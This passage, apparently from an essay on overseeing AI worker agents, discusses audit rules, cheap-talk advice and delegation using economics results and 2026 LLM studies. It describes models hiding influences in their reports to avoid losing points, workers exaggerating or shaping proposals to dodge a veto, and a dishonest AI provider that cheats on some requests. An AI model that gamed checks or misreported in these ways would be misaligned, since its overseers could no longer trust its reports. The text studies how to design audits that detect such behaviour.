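Checking mainly what a report emphasizes can encourage a worker to leave things out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that report how much each part of a question influenced their answer. The researchers check a report by changing one part of the question several times and seeing how often the answer changes. With only a few trials, even an honest report loses some points by chance. If the researchers check the parts that the model calls important, the model can avoid losing points by calling nothing important.

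Zhang and colleagues propose reserving some checks for parts chosen regardless of the report. The share needed depends on how noisy the checks are. If changing any part alters the answer half the time and each check uses three trials, their formulas imply that more than a quarter of the checks must be chosen this way for honest reporting to have a higher payoff than reporting nothing. When they explained the payoffs to five commercial models, the models almost always switched between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully as the checking rule changed. A planner should therefore check some things that the report doesn't mention, such as whether a small patch exists.

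Over many reports, even poor checks can reveal a problem. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the example of a dishonest AI service provider that cheats on 10% of requests. If a check detects only 1% of the cheating, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The biased worker in the running example wrongly recommends a rewrite in 28 of 100 cases. If a check exposes a quarter of these errors, 42 randomly chosen checks give a 95% chance of exposing at least one. However, one exposed error would not establish that the worker is biased.

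### Discounting advice or deferring to it

If a planner can't check a report, it can discount the advice to allow for the worker's bias, or let the worker decide. Economists call advice "cheap talk" when it takes no resources to give and can't be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased adviser will in effect reveal only a range that contains the truth.

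Suppose the planner must decide how many hours to spend on a module. The right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the worker knows it. The worker always wants 10 hours more than the right number, which is a bias of 0.1 if 100 hours counts as 1. The planner and the worker each lose the square of the difference between the hours chosen and the hours they want.

If the planner subtracted 10 from whatever the worker said, the worker would add 20. The planner would then subtract 20, and the exact numbers would soon mean nothing. But the worker can still credibly say whether the right number is below or above 30. The planner then picks the middle of the range, which is 15 or 65 hours. If the right number is exactly 30, the worker wants 40 hours, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. Below 30 it prefers the low message, and above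 30 the high one. With this bias, no more than two messages can work. The ranges have lengths of 0.3 and 0.7, so the planner's average loss is

(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031.

If the worker decides, it always spends 10 hours too many, and the planner loses only 0.1² = 0.01. The planner can do slightly better by limiting the hours. Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* gives the best limit as 1 minus the bias, which here is 0.9, or 90 hours.

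| Planner's choice | Hours spent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the worker | 50 | 0.083 |
| Asks for advice and decides | 15 or 65 | 0.031 |
| Lets the worker decide | 10 too many | 0.010 |
| Lets the worker decide, up to 90 hours | 10 too many, up to the limit | 0.009 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved that a decision-maker does better to let a better-informed agent decide than to ask for its advice, unless their conflict of interest is large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. A worker that expects a veto has a reason to shape its proposals to avoid one.

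These results assume that the planner knows the worker's bias, that the worker knows the right answer, and that the planner has no information of its own. Squared losses also favor deferring, because they penalize a small, constant error only lightly. With a bias above about 29 hours, letting the worker decide without a limit is worse than ignoring the worker and spending 50 hours. With a bias above 50 hours, the planner shouldn't delegate even with a limit.

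Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) showed in *Communication Breakdown* that a decision-maker who is unsure of an expert's bias may do better by asking for advice and keeping control than by delegating. If a worker's bias is equally likely to be 10 or 50 hours, letting the worker decide without a limit loses 0.13 on average, which is worse than ignoring the worker. Liang found that advice can also beat delegation when a decision-maker can reach the informed party only through a biased intermediary. A planner whose workers start their own workers may be in that position.

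*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which managers could ask informed workers for advice or let them choose a project. Managers often made the choice themselves. Workers almost always told the truth when both sides wanted the same project and distorted their messages mainly when interests conflicted, so their advice was more useful than the simplest version of the theory predicted.

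Discounting may work even better with language models. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a setup like the one above, with biases from 0 to 0.12. The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias instead of giving vague ranges. A planner that knew this could subtract the bias and recover nearly the right answer, which would be better than deferring. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

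The models could be vague. When told how many ranges the theory predicted, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated one of the correct ranges in 84–99% of its messages. But vagueness would not have helped the models in this experiment, because the receiver had already learned to interpret each model's messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also didn't train the models on the game. A worker rewarded in training for getting more hours could learn to exaggerate further once planners began to subtract its bias.

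When the planner must choose between two options, such as rewriting or repairing, it has no number to adjust. Following every recommendation means deferring to the worker, which makes sense only if the worker's recommendations lead to better results than the default of always repairing.

A planner can also leave some decisions to the worker and keep others. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested Jev, a system that took over selected high-level decisions from six host models in three workflows. Whether Jev helped depended on which decisions it took over, though the experiment mainly measured final results rather than the quality of each decision. In the running example, the planner could let the worker decide how to write a patch but keep the choice between rewriting and repairing, for which it has a reasonable default and can set criteria in advance.
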